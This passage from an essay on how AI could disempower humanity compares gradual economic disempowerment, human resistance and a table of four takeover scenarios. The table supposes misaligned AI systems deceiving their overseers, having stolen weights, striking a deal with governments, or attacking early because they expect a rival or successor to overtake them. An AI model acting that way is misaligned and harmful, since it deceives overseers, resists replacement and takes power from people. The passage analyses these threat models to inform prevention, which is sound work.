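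They also expect the changes to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the money on influencing politics and public opinion, which makes further automation easier. Young people may stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, leaving employers with fewer people to hire. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar dependence, in which AI sets the pace of an operation, keeping up takes more AI, and people gradually lose the skills they would need to take over again.

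People might not notice their share of the economy shrinking, because they could still be getting richer. Suppose their spending starts at 70% of the economy and grows by 2% a year, while the economy as a whole grows by 20%. After 20 years, they can buy about 50% more than at the start, but their spending is less than 3% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They also describe an absolute form, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford to live, however rich the economy is.

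*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for a tax on AI, compares a future in which governments no longer need workers to countries that live on oil. Those governments don't depend on their citizens' work for revenue, so they have less reason to look after their citizens. The comparison is useful, but oil countries have developed differently. Saudi Arabia gives its citizens many benefits but little political power, whereas Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Norway's example supports the paper's advice to pass the tax before governments stop needing workers, since institutions from before a windfall can survive it.

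Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios like this leave out how people would react. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, as did farm workers in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to diverge, so people needn't lose influence everywhere at once. He thinks fear of what AI may become could cause a sudden break in society before the most powerful systems exist.

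He is right that people would probably fight back, but they might not win. The machine-breakers didn't stop the machines for long, even though their rulers still needed people to work and serve in the army. The outcome would depend on how early people acted, because a strike achieves nothing once AI can do all the strikers' jobs. A violent conflict might also be the kind of crisis in which Christiano expects automated systems to fail together.

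It is also hard to say when the loss becomes permanent. People delegate decisions all the time and take them back when they dislike the results. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore uses "permanent disempowerment" only for cases where people have lost their influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. Kulveit and colleagues make a strong case that people could lose much of their bargaining power, but a weaker one that the loss would be irreversible everywhere. They also admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it.

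### How the scenarios compare

The four scenarios require different kinds of prevention, and a warning of one may tell people nothing about another.

| Scenario | Who acts | Lead needed | Likely first warning | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal between rivals | Misaligned systems and the governments that use them | Less than for a single-system takeover, because the allies combine their strength | Signs of deception, or stolen weights | Better protection of weights, inspections, and an aligned rival with more chips |
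| Early attempt | A system that expects a rival or its successor to overtake it | None, since the attacker may already be behind | A failed attack by a weaker system | Quick repairs after each failure, and better options for a system that doesn't attack |
| Joint failure | Many widely used systems reacting to the same crisis | None | Serious failures of individual systems | Staff and equipment that can run essential services without AI |
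| Loss of control without a coup | Companies, governments and customers, mostly within the law | An advantage over human workers, not over other AI | People's falling share of income and decisions, even as they get richer | Political rights and incomes that don't depend on work, and shared limits on competition |
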